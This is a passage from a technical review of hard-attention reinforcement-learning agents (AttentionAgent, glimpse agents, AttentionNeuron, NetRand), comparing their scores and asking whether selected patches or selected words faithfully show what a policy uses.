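Pinto compared the agents with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one agent's scores tend to rank above the other's. In CarRacing, the region agent's lead is far too large to be explained by chance variation between test episodes ($p = 1.1 \times 10^{-22}$). The confidence intervals imply that its score varied by about 13 points from one episode to the next, compared with about 60 for the retrained AttentionAgent, so much of its lead probably comes from having fewer bad episodes. The region agent's average is within 4 points of AttentionAgent's published 914, after an eighth of the training episodes. These statistics compare finished agents, so training either design again could change the gap.

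In TakeCover, the small region agent did about as well as the retrained AttentionAgent ($p = 0.414$). The version with K = 10 did better ($p = 2.8 \times 10^{-5}$), but Pinto also gave it longer keys and queries and larger filters, so the gain may not come from K alone. Its lead over AttentionAgent's published score of 1125 is only about one standard error.

The small TakeCover agent also shows how information can disappear before selection. This agent follows the rightmost monster and ignores the fireballs. Pinto's images of the processing stages show that the fireballs are already gone after the colours are rounded, so the selector has no fireball regions to choose from. A viewer who saw only the selected region could not tell whether the fireballs had disappeared before selection or the selector had ranked them low.

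The region agent trained 2.7 times faster than AttentionAgent in CarRacing, taking 36.5 hours instead of 97, and 2.6 times faster in TakeCover with K = 1. The hardware differed, since AttentionAgent used a graphics card and the region agent ran on an ordinary processor. The number of comparisons in the selector fell far more than the training time, so most of the remaining time must go on other work, such as finding the regions and running the game.

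Pinto did not repeat the tests with changed scenes, where regions may be more fragile than patches. A slight change in brightness can push a colour across the rounding threshold. If road and grass were then rounded to the same colour, they would merge into one region with a meaningless centre. Running the method on the modified tasks that Tang and Ha released would show whether this happens.

Pinto names a version trainable with gradients as a goal for future work. *SegDAC* (2025) describes an agent that achieves this differently. A fixed segmentation program, guided by a list of object names, finds the regions, and a transformer trained with gradients processes all of them and learns which ones matter. The agent doesn't make a hard cut, so it has no short list of selected regions to display.

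### Into the maze

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn to navigate in simulation and then handle real camera images. They trained it in DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D game levels. According to *DeepMind Lab* (2016), some navigation levels generate a new maze every episode, while others keep the same layout and put the goal either in a fixed place or in a new place each time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used levels with fixed layouts. The agent earns 10 points each time it reaches the goal and 1 point for each apple on the way.

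The design is almost unchanged. The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image, which gives 225 patches, and passes the positions of the top ten to a 16-unit LSTM. The three outputs now control turning, sidestepping and moving forwards or backwards, so the baseline agent again has 3,667 parameters. It acts on every fourth frame, or 900 times in a one-minute episode. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues evolved it with CMA-ES for 1,200 generations, using 64 candidates and 8 episodes per candidate. Because rewards are rare in a maze, they also gave it 0.1 points during training for each new place it visited.

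Positions alone can be useful in a maze because of perspective. If the camera is at height $H$ and has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point on the floor at distance $z$ appears

$$y = \frac{fH}{z}$$

pixels below the horizon. The base of a wall twice as far away is therefore half as far below the horizon. Agents that saw only colour tended to select the high-contrast boundaries between floor, walls and sky, and the rows of those patches could tell the controller how close the walls were.

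The agents scored above 60 in the small maze with a fixed goal after fewer than 100 million training steps. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu et al., 2016) reports averages of 79 to 119 for much larger, gradient-trained agents in a small fixed maze, and its figures imply about 95 for a professional player. The comparison is rough because those agents had sharper images and a different set of actions, and each average covers only the best five of 64 runs. The agent that averaged 79 had no memory, and Mirowski and colleagues suggest that such an agent may simply react to what it sees or follow the walls. A score above 60 is therefore not evidence that the patch agent remembers the maze.

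### Depth, overlap and K

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues varied the agent's settings and tested the results over 200 trials in each of several mazes. When they added a depth channel, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel, the selector picked more apples, stretches of floor and vertical corners, and fewer wall patterns and score panels. The researchers call these selections more human-like, judging by how plausible they seem. Agents that received only depth also did well in unfamiliar mazes, probably because colours and textures differ between mazes while the geometry of a corridor stays much the same.

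Agents with non-overlapping patches scored as high as any others in training and did better in new mazes. The researchers suggest that without overlap, the selected patches have to spread out instead of bunching up on one feature. Choromanski and colleagues also found an advantage for patches without overlap in their robot task. But the two non-overlapping settings in the maze study also left gaps between patches. One used 3-pixel patches at 4-pixel steps and the other 7-pixel patches at 8-pixel steps. By the patch formula, the first covers only 56% of the image and the second 77%. The rest of the image never reached the selector, apparently without harming the score.

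Reducing K from 10 to 5 raised the score in the training maze but lowered it in new ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this as overfitting and link it to the controller's smaller input. In the noise version of CarRacing, a smaller K had lowered the score even on the training task, so the best K seems to depend on what information the patch positions must provide.

Agents that trained in a larger maze with a moving goal coped better with new mazes. The bonus for exploring sped up learning but lowered final scores. Agents penalized for hitting walls avoided collisions by staying put.

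### Photographs judged by eye

The researchers then ran selectors from the simulation on photographs and video of real places. They report that the patches fell on useful features even in images with low contrast and unfamiliar colours. They judged this by looking at the images, and no robot acted on the selections, so the result doesn't show that the agent could find its way through a real building.

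Some of the pictures also show more patches than the trained controller could use, because the researchers increased K after training, to 80 in one example. The selector can do this because it scores every patch regardless of K, but a controller trained with ten patches has input weights for only 20 coordinates. A picture with 80 patches therefore shows how the selector ranks the scene rather than the controller's input.

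### Choosing where to look before looking

AttentionAgent's selector reads the whole current frame $x_t$ and then chooses positions from it. A glimpse agent receives only the part of the frame around a location $l_{t-1}$ that it chose at the previous step. If $\rho$ is the operation that cuts out this part, called the glimpse, then

$$z_t = \rho(x_t, l_{t-1}), \qquad l_t \sim p(l \mid z_1, \ldots, z_t).$$

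A change outside the glimpse therefore cannot affect the current action or the choice of the next location. In AttentionAgent, the same change could alter the ranking, which is one reason to expect glimpses to show more faithfully what the policy can see. However, the glimpse agent can miss things, because a fireball that appears outside the glimpse cannot influence where it looks next, whereas AttentionAgent could select the fireball at once.

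Querido and colleagues classify AttentionAgent's attention as soft because they reserve "hard" for networks that leave parts of the input unprocessed. By the definition used so far, both agents have hard attention.

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) introduced the glimpse in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*. Their network read handwritten digits through a series of small windows, choosing each location based on what it had already seen. With six windows of 8 by 8 pixels, it misread 1.29% of the digits, compared with 1.35% for an ordinary network that received the whole image. *FoAViS* (2026) notes that current systems of this kind still have the same five components: a way to cut out the glimpse, a network to process it, a memory, a policy for choosing the next location and a module for the task.

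Unlike an image of a digit, a game changes after every glimpse. Querido and colleagues gave their agent two LSTMs. One receives the features of the glimpse and produces the action. The other receives both the features and the glimpse's location, and its output sets the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from which the agent draws the next location. As described earlier, this random draw makes a policy gradient possible, so PPO can train the choice of both location and action.

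This reverses what AttentionAgent passes on, because the network that chooses the glimpse agent's actions receives the contents of the glimpse without its position.

### The coarse outer patches

The glimpse also extends well beyond its sharp centre, so these agents lack detail more than coverage. In the Atari games, the best version uses three nested patches, 40, 80 and 160 pixels wide, and shrinks the two larger ones to 40 by 40. The agent processes 4,800 pixels instead of the full frame's 33,600, or 86% fewer, but the outermost patch spans the full width of the frame and 76% of its area, at a quarter of the original resolution. In CarRacing, the best two-patch version covers 69% of the frame.

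The table gives test scores averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Agent | Pong | Space Invaders | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.8 ± 0.1 | 2222 ± 201 | 824 ± 8 |
| PPO with LSTM | 19.9 ± 0.4 | 813 ± 112 | 660 ± 24 |
| Glimpse agent | 19.8 ± 0.9 | 544 ± 167 | 641 ± 57 |
| Random glimpses | −20.2 ± 0.1 | 467 ± 51 | 590 ± 13 |

Querido and colleagues conclude that their agent matches PPO with an LSTM in two of the three games. In CarRacing, it scores well below AttentionAgent, even though it has about 2.2 million parameters, 600 times as many as AttentionAgent. But it trained for only 5 million steps, or about 5,000 full-length episodes, while AttentionAgent trained for 8.2 million episodes.

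Only Pong gives clear evidence that where the agent looks matters. With three runs per agent, its lead over random glimpses is about 0.8 standard errors in Space Invaders and 1.5 in CarRacing. Even in Pong, the agent may have needed a steady view more than a well-chosen one. Its gaze mostly stayed slightly above the centre of the screen, and it probably located both paddles with the coarse outer patch. Random glimpses made the view jump about, so positions would be hard to judge.

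The results for the other glimpse sizes support the same conclusion. In Pong, a single 40-pixel patch scored −20.2, and no version whose outermost patch was narrower than the 160-pixel frame averaged above zero. However, four patches that covered the full width but had a sharp centre of only 20 pixels still scored −15.8. Querido and colleagues did not test an agent with its gaze fixed at the centre, which would have been a useful comparison.

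### Fixed views and misleading heat maps

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, compared moving views with fixed ones. They trained agents on 26 Atari games with a window of 20, 30 or 50 pixels on an 84-pixel frame. The moving window beat fixed windows at the centre, upper left and lower right. With 50-pixel windows, its lead over the centre and lower right was fairly small, but the lead grew as the windows shrank. Keeping the gaze near the centre, as in Pong, is therefore reasonable when the window is large.

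After one million training steps, Shang and Ryoo's agent scored 0.81 when it could see only a moving 50-pixel window, on a scale where a standard agent with the full frame scores 1. With random views, it scored 0.37. When they added a coarse 20 by 20 pixel version of the surroundings, their agent slightly outscored the full-frame agent. By five million steps, the full-frame agent had reached 4.1 on the same scale, and the agents with the restricted view and no coarse surroundings were learning more slowly.

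Their agent also earns an extra reward based on where it looks. A separate network predicts the agent's last action from two successive views, and poor predictions reduce the agent's reward. Without this reward, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.42. The reward favours views that include the player's own character, since its movements reveal the action, so the window may stay there even when the next decision depends on something else. *Eye, Robot* (2025) uses a more direct incentive, rewarding a robot's gaze policy when the arm's predicted movements match demonstrated ones.

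Researchers often summarise an agent's gaze with a heat map of everywhere it looked during an episode. Querido and colleagues made such maps, and in CarRacing the glimpses spread into a bordered shape that they could not explain. Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Eyes*, trained an agent with Shang and Ryoo's method and compared its gaze with that of people playing the same Atari games. The heat maps were similar, at least early in an episode, but the agent and the people looked at places in a different order. In one scene from Asterix, the player's character was in the top left corner while the agent kept looking at an empty area at the middle right. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that heat maps can hide fundamentally different ways of looking, because they don't record when each glimpse happened.

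## Sensory-neuron agents that accept shuffled patches

AttentionAgent's controller acts on the screen positions of ten patches. Shuffling squares of the screen would make those positions meaningless, and the car would leave the road. In 2021, Tang and Ha introduced AttentionNeuron, an input layer that copes with such shuffling, in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*. For CarRacing, they placed it in front of AttentionAgent's selector. The combined agent still selects ten items from every frame, but from AttentionNeuron's output instead of the screen patches.

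The motivation for sensory-neuron agents was sensory substitution, in which people learn to receive through one sense what usually reaches them through another. *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021) gives the example of an electrode grid on the tongue that lets its wearer "see". People need weeks, months or years to adapt to such changes. Most neural networks never adapt, because each input weight is tied to a fixed position in the input.

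A function $f$ is permutation-invariant if $f(x[s]) = f(x)$ for every list of inputs $x$ and every reordering $s$. Training an ordinary network on shuffled inputs is a poor way to get this property because 256 patches have 256! possible orders. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, add that a network trained on pictures at several angles can interpolate to the angles in between, but two orderings have nothing between them to interpolate to. AttentionNeuron is permutation-invariant by construction, even if it is trained only on ordered inputs.

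### One shared network for every input

In CarRacing, the agent converts the last four frames to greyscale, stacks them and cuts the 96 by 96 pixel stack into 256 non-overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels. Each patch holds 144 brightness values, from 36 pixels in each of the four frames.

Each patch goes to its own "sensory neuron", a small module that receives nothing else from the screen. All 256 modules share the same weights, so none can specialise in the top left corner or the instrument strip. Each module produces a key and a value. To make the key, it subtracts each frame from the next, which gives 3 × 36 = 108 differences, and appends the three numbers of the agent's last action. The value is the patch's 144 brightness numbers.

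The queries do not come from the screen at all. They form a fixed table $Q$ with 1,024 rows of eight numbers, which the program computes from the row numbers with the positional encoding of the Transformer. Tang and Ha found that a fixed table encouraged more distinct outputs than a learned one. With the keys in a matrix $K$ and the values in a matrix $V$, the layer's output at step $t$ is

$$m_t = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(KW_k)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right) V W_v.$$

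The learned matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ convert every query, key and value into 16 numbers, so $d_q = 16$. Together they hold only 4,208 weights. The output $m_t$ has 1,024 rows, one for each query. Each row, called a code, is a weighted average of all 256 converted patches.

The formula contains no patch coordinates, so the agent has to infer where patches lie from content and movement. When the car turns, patches to its left change differently from patches to its right, so the frame differences and the last action together can indicate roughly where a patch lies. The same combination helps in robot tasks, where the readings from different legs have the same range and change in similar ways. A module can distinguish them by how they respond to the agent's actions.

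This may explain an odd habit of the first CarRacing agent, which jittered left and right even on straight road. Tang and Ha suspect that constant steering made the frame differences more informative. They suppressed the habit by blending each new set of codes with the previous one,

$$m_t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m_t + \alpha\, m_{t-1},$$

where a small extra network computes $\alpha$ from the controller's memory and the last action. As a result, the codes also carry traces of earlier frames.

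### Why the order drops out

Three inputs and one query are enough to show the invariance. Let $e_i$ be the exponential of the query's scaled product with key $i$, and $v_i$ the converted value. The code is

$$y = \frac{e_1 v_1 + e_2 v_2 + e_3 v_3}{e_1 + e_2 + e_3}.$$

Suppose the exponentials are 5, 3 and 2 and the values are 10, 20 and 40. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $y = 5 + 6 + 8 = 19$. If the same inputs arrive in the order third, first, second, the exponentials are 2, 5 and 3, which still sum to 10, and $y = 8 + 5 + 6 = 19$. The output is the same because each key stays paired with its value and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

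The queries have to stay fixed for this to work. AttentionAgent computes its queries from the patches, so its scores move with them.

Fixed queries also let the layer accept any number of inputs. Duplicating all three inputs in the example doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so $y$ stays at 19. For non-visual tasks, Tang and Ha replaced the softmax with a tanh function, which doesn't divide by a total, so duplicating the inputs would double the output. In the cart-pole tests with extra inputs, they compensated by halving the layer's output.

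A shuffle that lasts for a whole episode is a weak test because the algebra guarantees the result. Reshuffling during play, removing patches and changing the scene are more informative tests.

### Cart-pole, Ant and Pong

In the cart-pole task, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it, using five readings such as the cart's speed. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent with AttentionNeuron averaged 472 ± 426 points with ordered readings and 471 with shuffled ones. An ordinary two-layer network fell from 593 to 38 when the readings were shuffled. With ordered readings, the AttentionNeuron agent scored about a fifth lower than the ordinary network, a gap of more than six standard errors. Tang and Ha attribute this gap to the time each module needs to identify which reading it receives. Adding five channels of pure noise lowered the AttentionNeuron agent's score only to 461.

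Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints and 28 readings. The evolved agent scored 2576 ± 75 with shuffled readings, while an ordinary network scored 2700 with ordered readings and 232 with shuffled ones. Tang and Ha also tried behaviour cloning, which uses gradients to train a network to imitate an existing agent's actions. A clone with the same architecture as the evolved agent scored 2034 ± 948, and a larger clone scored 2579 ± 457.

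The Pong agent also learned by behaviour cloning, with a PPO agent as its teacher. The agent's sensory-neuron layer turns 196 patches into 400 codes, arranges them in a 20 by 20 grid and passes them to a convolutional network. The agent scored a perfect 21 on shuffled screens.

Tang and Ha then removed patches at random, keeping the same ones missing throughout an episode. According to Ha and Tang, an agent trained on only 30% of the patches, about 59 of the 196, played as well as the game's built-in opponent. When given all the patches, it won every game without further training. An agent trained on 20% rarely won, but it also improved when given the full screen.

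No part of the Pong policy receives the removed patches, whereas AttentionAgent discards patches only after they have taken part in the vote. A drawing of the remaining Pong patches would therefore show exactly what the policy currently receives, but not which patches matter, because they were chosen at random.

Reshuffling during play produced very different results in the four tasks:

| New order every | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
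|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 107 ± 146 | 2053 ± 225 | −20 ± 1 | 732 ± 161 |
| 100 steps | 242 ± 254 | 2406 ± 178 | −10 ± 12 | 768 ± 167 |
| 500 steps | 407 ± 380 | 2548 ± 87 | 18 ± 9 | 805 ± 158 |
| Never | 472 ± 426 | 2576 ± 75 | 21 ± 0 | 801 ± 147 |

The invariance holds only while each module keeps receiving the same signal. In cart-pole and Ant, every module is an LSTM with its own memory. After a reshuffle, a module that has been receiving the pole's angle may receive the cart's speed, and its memory is misleading until the module adjusts.

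The image-based agents keep only four frames, so the confusion should pass within a few steps. This fits the CarRacing results, where the only reshuffling interval that lowers the score by more than chance would explain is 25 steps (69 points, or about three standard errors). It fits Pong less well, because the agent's layer has the same short memory but the agent loses nearly every point. A brief wrong move in Pong can lose a point immediately, whereas a car can steer back onto the road. The Pong agent was also trained to imitate a teacher, whose games may have contained few examples of recovering from such mistakes.

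### CarRacing with two layers of attention

In CarRacing, AttentionNeuron's 1,024 codes form a 32 by 32 grid, which AttentionAgent's selector treats as an image with 16 channels. Tang and Ha set the selector's window to a single cell, so the codes vote for one another as the patches did before. The selector keeps the ten codes with the most votes, and the LSTM controller acts on their positions in the grid.

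Tang and Ha evolved both layers and the controller together with CMA-ES. Training took 4,000 generations, or 16.4 million episodes, twice as many as for AttentionAgent. It ran for ten days on 256 processors, about seven years of processor time.

The main test replaced the grass with four pictures that the agent had never seen. The table uses the paper's names for them. KOF stands for The King of Fighters, and ukiyo-e is a style of Japanese woodblock print.

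They also compared the agent with NetRand, a training method from *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019). NetRand passes the input image through a single convolutional layer whose weights it redraws at random in every training iteration. This changes the colours and textures but keeps the layout, which pushes the agent to rely on layout. An extra training term penalises differences between the network's internal features for the altered image and the original. When Lee and colleagues trained agents on one level of the platform game CoinRun and changed only the background, NetRand raised the success rate from 34.6% to 78.1%.

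NetRand alone did poorly in CarRacing, so Tang and Ha also placed it in front of AttentionAgent and evolved the combination.

| Agent | Training scene | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
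| AttentionNeuron + AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

AttentionNeuron clearly helps an agent that otherwise hardly moves along the track. However, it lowers the score in the training scene by 100 points, and the new agent falls well short of the 900 needed to solve the game. Tang and Ha describe the drops on most of the new backgrounds as mild, which is fair for KOF and Ukiyoe, where the score falls by less than a fifth. The score falls by 37% on Mt. Fuji and by 79% on DS, where it corresponds to visiting about a quarter of the track.

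The comparison with the NetRand combination is much closer than the one with AttentionAgent. AttentionNeuron scores almost 700 points higher on KOF and 206 lower on Mt. Fuji. The two are level on Ukiyoe, and AttentionNeuron leads by 49 points on DS, about 2.5 standard errors. Averaged over the four backgrounds, AttentionNeuron scores 495 and the NetRand combination 359. Without KOF, the NetRand combination leads 496 to 445. Four backgrounds are a small sample, and a second training run could change the order again.

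A person can also draw the selector's ten choices on the screen afterwards with NetRand, but not with AttentionNeuron, where the selections no longer mark places on the screen. NetRand changes how the image looks, but the selector still chooses squares of that image.

### Where the robustness could come from

Shuffling the patches at the start of an episode changes none of the codes, so an agent that trains on shuffled screens has exactly the same experience as one that trains on ordered screens. Any improvement therefore has to come from the architecture or the input format, although Ha and Tang credit part of it to the extra difficulty of training on unordered observations.

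Tang and Ha also suggest that the first layer learns to remove irrelevant information before the hard selection. This is plausible, but the new agent differs from AttentionAgent in several other ways. It works in greyscale, so unfamiliar hues can affect it only through their brightness. It also receives four frames at once, and its keys record only change.

The last difference could matter a great deal. A patch of flat grass looks the same in successive frames, so its 108 differences are zero and its key contains only the last action. All such patches get equal weight from a given query. If a background picture stays still on the screen, its patches have zero differences too, and so the same keys as grass. The attention weights would then be the same as in the training scene, whatever the picture showed, and only the values would change. If the picture scrolls with the track, this advantage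 disappears.

Tang and Ha did not test these explanations separately. A useful control would be to evolve AttentionAgent on greyscale frame differences without the extra layer. The NetRand results show that the original selector can work on some of these pictures if its training includes enough visual variety, so the hard cut itself did not cause AttentionAgent's failure.

### What the cut selects, and what the highlights show

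Softmax weights are never zero, so each of the ten selected codes contains something from all 256 patches, along with traces of earlier frames.

The controller receives only the codes' positions, which have no fixed relation to the screen. The cell in row $a$ and column $b$ of the grid, counting from 0, holds the answer to query number $32a + b$, so neighbouring cells need not describe neighbouring parts of the road. The choice of ten cells from 1,024 can carry at most about 78 bits, slightly more than the original agent's 69, so the channel is about as narrow as before. But the selected positions now indicate which queries got a certain kind of answer, and a person cannot interpret them by looking at a picture of the track.

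Tang and Ha nevertheless published pictures with highlighted patches, which lie mostly along the edges of the road. They chose these patches using the attention matrix of the first, soft layer, which has a row for each of the 1,024 queries and a column for each of the 256 patches. In each row, they took the patch with the largest weight. Many rows share the same top patch, so only 10 to 20 different patches are highlighted at each step.

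The result is easy to confuse with AttentionAgent's picture of ten white squares because it looks similar and highlights a similar number of patches. The new highlights cover all 1,024 codes, including the 1,014 that the selector drops, so they show neither the controller's input nor the selector's choices. A patch can also have the largest weight in its row even if that weight is small. The average weight across 256 patches is 0.4%, and the picture does not show how far the largest weight exceeds it.

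The location of the highlights is weaker evidence than it looks. Road edges change from frame to frame while flat grass does not, so keys computed from frame differences will stand out there, perhaps even with random weights. Drawing the same picture for an untrained layer would show whether they do. Tang and Ha also point out that the highlights stay in the same places after shuffling, but the formula guarantees this because each patch keeps its weights wherever it appears in the list.

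A drawing closer to AttentionAgent's would use only the rows of the ten selected codes and shade each patch by its total weight across those rows. It would still omit the earlier frames and the other codes' influence on the vote.

### Averaging instead of attention

Pedersen and Risi asked how much of this machinery permutation invariance requires. They identify two conditions. No learned weight may belong to a particular place in the input list, and the network must combine its inputs into a summary whose size does not grow with their number. A plain average meets the second condition, so their model has no attention layer:

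$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i).$$

Here $g$ is a small recurrent network that keeps a separate memory for each input but uses the same weights for all of them. A second recurrent network processes the average, sends a signal back to the input networks and passes its output to two ordinary layers, which compute the action. The model is conceptually minimal but not small, with 24,064 parameters for a cart-pole task, or 5,584 without the feedback signal.

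They tested it on three simple control tasks, reshuffling the inputs as often as every five steps:

| Task | Averaging model, new order each episode | Averaging model, every 5 steps | Standard recurrent network, every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 485.2 ± 76.7 | 481.8 ± 86.7 | 23.1 ± 13.4 |
| Acrobot | −108.9 ± 57.9 | −104.5 ± 44.7 | −280.1 ± 106.1 |
| Mountain Car | −99.5 ± 5.7 | −107.5 ± 21.6 | −193.3 ± 20.9 |

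Each score is a mean over 1,000 episodes, and Pedersen and Risi ran evolution five times per model, which is more than in most work on AttentionNeuron. However, the table reports only each model's best run. The tasks have two to six inputs and no images, so the results don't show that averaging could replace attention in CarRacing.

The agents may also have little need to identify their inputs in these tasks. A version with no memory anywhere scored 496.1 in Cart-Pole with reshuffling every five steps, although evolution often failed to find such a solution within 5,000 generations. That network received four unlabelled numbers at each step and could not have tracked which was which. The pole starts upright in this version of the task. If it leans to the right or is falling to the right, a push to the right is usually correct, so the agent can often act well without knowing which of the two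 readings it has. Tang and Ha's swing-up task is harder, and frequent reshuffling hurt performance far more there.

Pedersen and Risi also extended the idea to the agent's outputs, which AttentionNeuron cannot handle in shuffled order. The extended model balanced the pole when the order of inputs and outputs stayed fixed for the episode, but it did worse the more often they reshuffled both. After each reshuffle, the agent has to act blindly at least once to find out what its outputs now do.

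### Nonlinear keys and faster training

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the training cost. Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, keep AttentionNeuron's design but transform the keys before the attention step:

$$K' = K^2 + 2K + Q\,|1+K|.$$

In CarRacing, $Q$ has 1,024 rows and $K$ has 256, and the paper doesn't explain how to combine them. One possible reading is that every query gets its own version of every key. The layer would still be permutation-invariant, because each version depends on only one patch and one fixed query.

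The reported gains are large. After 800 generations in CarRacing, the new agent scored 827 ± 34 and the original design scored 383 ± 184. In the other tasks where agents were evolved, the scores after 5,000 generations were 512 against 265 in cart-pole and 2582 against 327 in Ant. In Pong, the scores after 9,000 training iterations were 21 against −21.

These comparisons measure training speed, because Muzaffar and colleagues made them when the new agent had converged and the original had not. The new agent's score of 827 is within two standard errors of the 801 that Tang and Ha reported for the original after full training. CarRacing training took 700 generations instead of 4,000, but each generation took about twice as long, so training time on the same workstation fell only from 73 days to 25.

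The evidence for such a strong claim is thin. The paper reports no results from repeated training runs and no comparison of ordered and shuffled inputs. It announces a test of generalisation in CarRacing but gives no scores on new backgrounds. The results therefore cannot rule out that the faster agent has lost its tolerance for new scenes, which would outweigh the gain in speed.

*Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* (Adeel and Bilal, 2026) uses a closely related formula, with Tang and Ha's code as the baseline. After the longest training period, its cart-pole agent scored 536 with shuffled inputs, compared with 340 for the baseline. This support is not fully independent, because Muzaffar and colleagues thank Adeel for guidance on their work. For CarRacing, the paper shows only a training curve.

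One of their results also casts doubt on whether the new layer is still permutation-invariant. After the shortest training period, their agent scored 428 with ordered inputs and 267 with shuffled ones, while the baseline scored 279 with both. An exactly invariant layer should not produce a gap that large at any stage of training, except by chance, although the gap had almost vanished by the end.

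## Whether the selected patches show all that the policy sees

Tang and colleagues write that by discarding the low-scoring patches, AttentionAgent "becomes temporarily blind to other signals", and that drawing the remaining ten lets a person see directly what it attends to. A reader could take at least four different claims from this:

- The controller gets nothing from the unselected patches except through the choice of patches itself.
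- The whole policy is blind to the unselected patches.
- The action depends on the contents of the selected patches.
- The selected patches explain the action.

These claims sound alike, but an agent can satisfy one and fail another, and AttentionAgent does.

### What the controller receives

Let $x_t$ be the frame at step $t$, $z_t$ the list of ten positions in order of rank, $h_t$ everything that the LSTM carries over to the next step, and $a_t$ the action. With $S$ for the selector and $G$ for the controller, the agent computes

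$$z_t = S(x_t), \qquad (a_t, h_t) = G(z_t, h_{t-1}).$$

The frame appears only in the selector's equation. If the controller starts every episode with the same memory, the action depends on the lists up to that step and on nothing else:

$$a_t = F(z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_t).$$

Two episodes with the same lists therefore have the same actions, even if their frames differ. So the claim about the controller is true. An unselected patch can influence the controller only by changing which patches are on the list or their order.

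The equation also implies that recolouring a selected patch cannot change the action if the list stays the same at this step and at every earlier one, because the inputs to $F$ are then unchanged. The controller has no more direct access to the pixels inside a white square than to the grass around it.

This argument holds for any agent whose controller receives only positions, including the maze agents. It even holds for the AttentionNeuron agent in CarRacing, although each of its ten selected codes mixes all the patches. It does not hold for Choromanski and colleagues' agents, which pass on values computed from the selected patches.

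### An unselected patch can change the outcome

The policy as a whole can respond to changes in unselected patches, as the earlier vote among four patches shows. The keys were (1, −1, 1, 0) and the queries (2, −2, 0, 0). Here the selector keeps only the top patch (K = 1), and the third patch's key changes from 1 to −1. The table gives each patch's importance before and after this change, and after a different edit for comparison.

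| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **1.816** | 1.054 | 0.565 | 0.565 | Patch 1 |
| Third patch's key changed from 1 to −1 | 1.054 | **1.816** | 0.565 | 0.565 | Patch 2 |
| First patch's query changed from 2 to 1.5 | **1.628** | 1.060 | 0.656 | 0.656 | Patch 1 |

In the original frame, the third patch gives 0.776 of its vote to the first patch and 0.014 to the second. The new key swaps these amounts, so the second patch is selected instead of the first and the controller receives different coordinates. The third patch's importance stays at 0.565, far too low for it to be selected in either case. Between the two drawings, the white square moves from the first patch to the second, although neither patch has changed.

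The result does not depend on the simplifications. Restoring the divisor $\sqrt{147}$ reduces the winner's importance to 1.046, but the switch still occurs. With K = 2, the selector keeps the first and second patches both times but reverses their order, which matters because the controller has separate weights for each place in the list.

In the real agent, a patch's key and query both come from its 147 colour values, so an edit usually changes both. But keeping the four query numbers fixed imposes only four conditions on those values, which leaves 143 dimensions of possible edits. Some of those edits change the key, unless the key templates happen to be combinations of the query templates. Real edits are more limited, because colour values must stay between 0 and 1 and neighbouring patches share pixels.

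The size of the effect is harder to determine. In every frame, 519 of the 529 votes come from patches that the selector then discards. Changing one patch's key changes only that patch's vote, which can shift one patch's lead over another by less than two votes. That might be enough when tenth and eleventh place are close. Changing the colour of all the grass would change hundreds of votes. But as noted earlier, large constants in the keys would make all the votes alike, so judging how much these changes matter requires the evolved weights.

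The glimpse agents and the Pong agent with randomly removed patches do pass this test.

### What the contents of a selected patch do

The last row of the table shows a change to the first patch, which the selector picks. Its query falls from 2 to 1.5 and all the scores shift, but the selector still picks it, so the controller receives the same coordinates as before. In this example, editing the selected patch does not affect the action, while editing an unselected one can.

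A patch's contents do affect the policy through the ranking. If a program painted wall texture over a fireball, that patch would probably drop out of the top ten. Tang and colleagues rely on this when they argue that the agent has learned what to attend to as well as where.

So the action depends on the contents of the selected patches only in this indirect sense. It also depends on the contents of the discarded patches in this sense, because they enter the same formula, but only the selected patches have their positions passed on.

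### Classifiers that select words

Researchers in text classification have had the same dispute and have more experiments to draw on. In the models they argue about, a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) calls the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other text to use. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that the unselected parts of the input contribute nothing to the prediction.

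This guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole model, for the same reason as in the four-patch vote. The selector takes the entire text as input, so a word it leaves out can determine which words it keeps. Liu and colleagues describe a selector that includes a dash in its selection if it classifies a review as negative. The predictor then only has to check for a dash.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct a similar case in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. An ordinary classifier reads a whole film review and decides whether it is positive. The selector then passes on the first word if the decision is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and the predictor learns to tell the two cases apart. The model is as accurate as the classifier inside it, but the selected words explain nothing about its decisions. If the selector instead passes on the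 three most positive words after a positive decision and the three most negative after a negative one, the selection looks sensible but hides the basis of the decision just as well.

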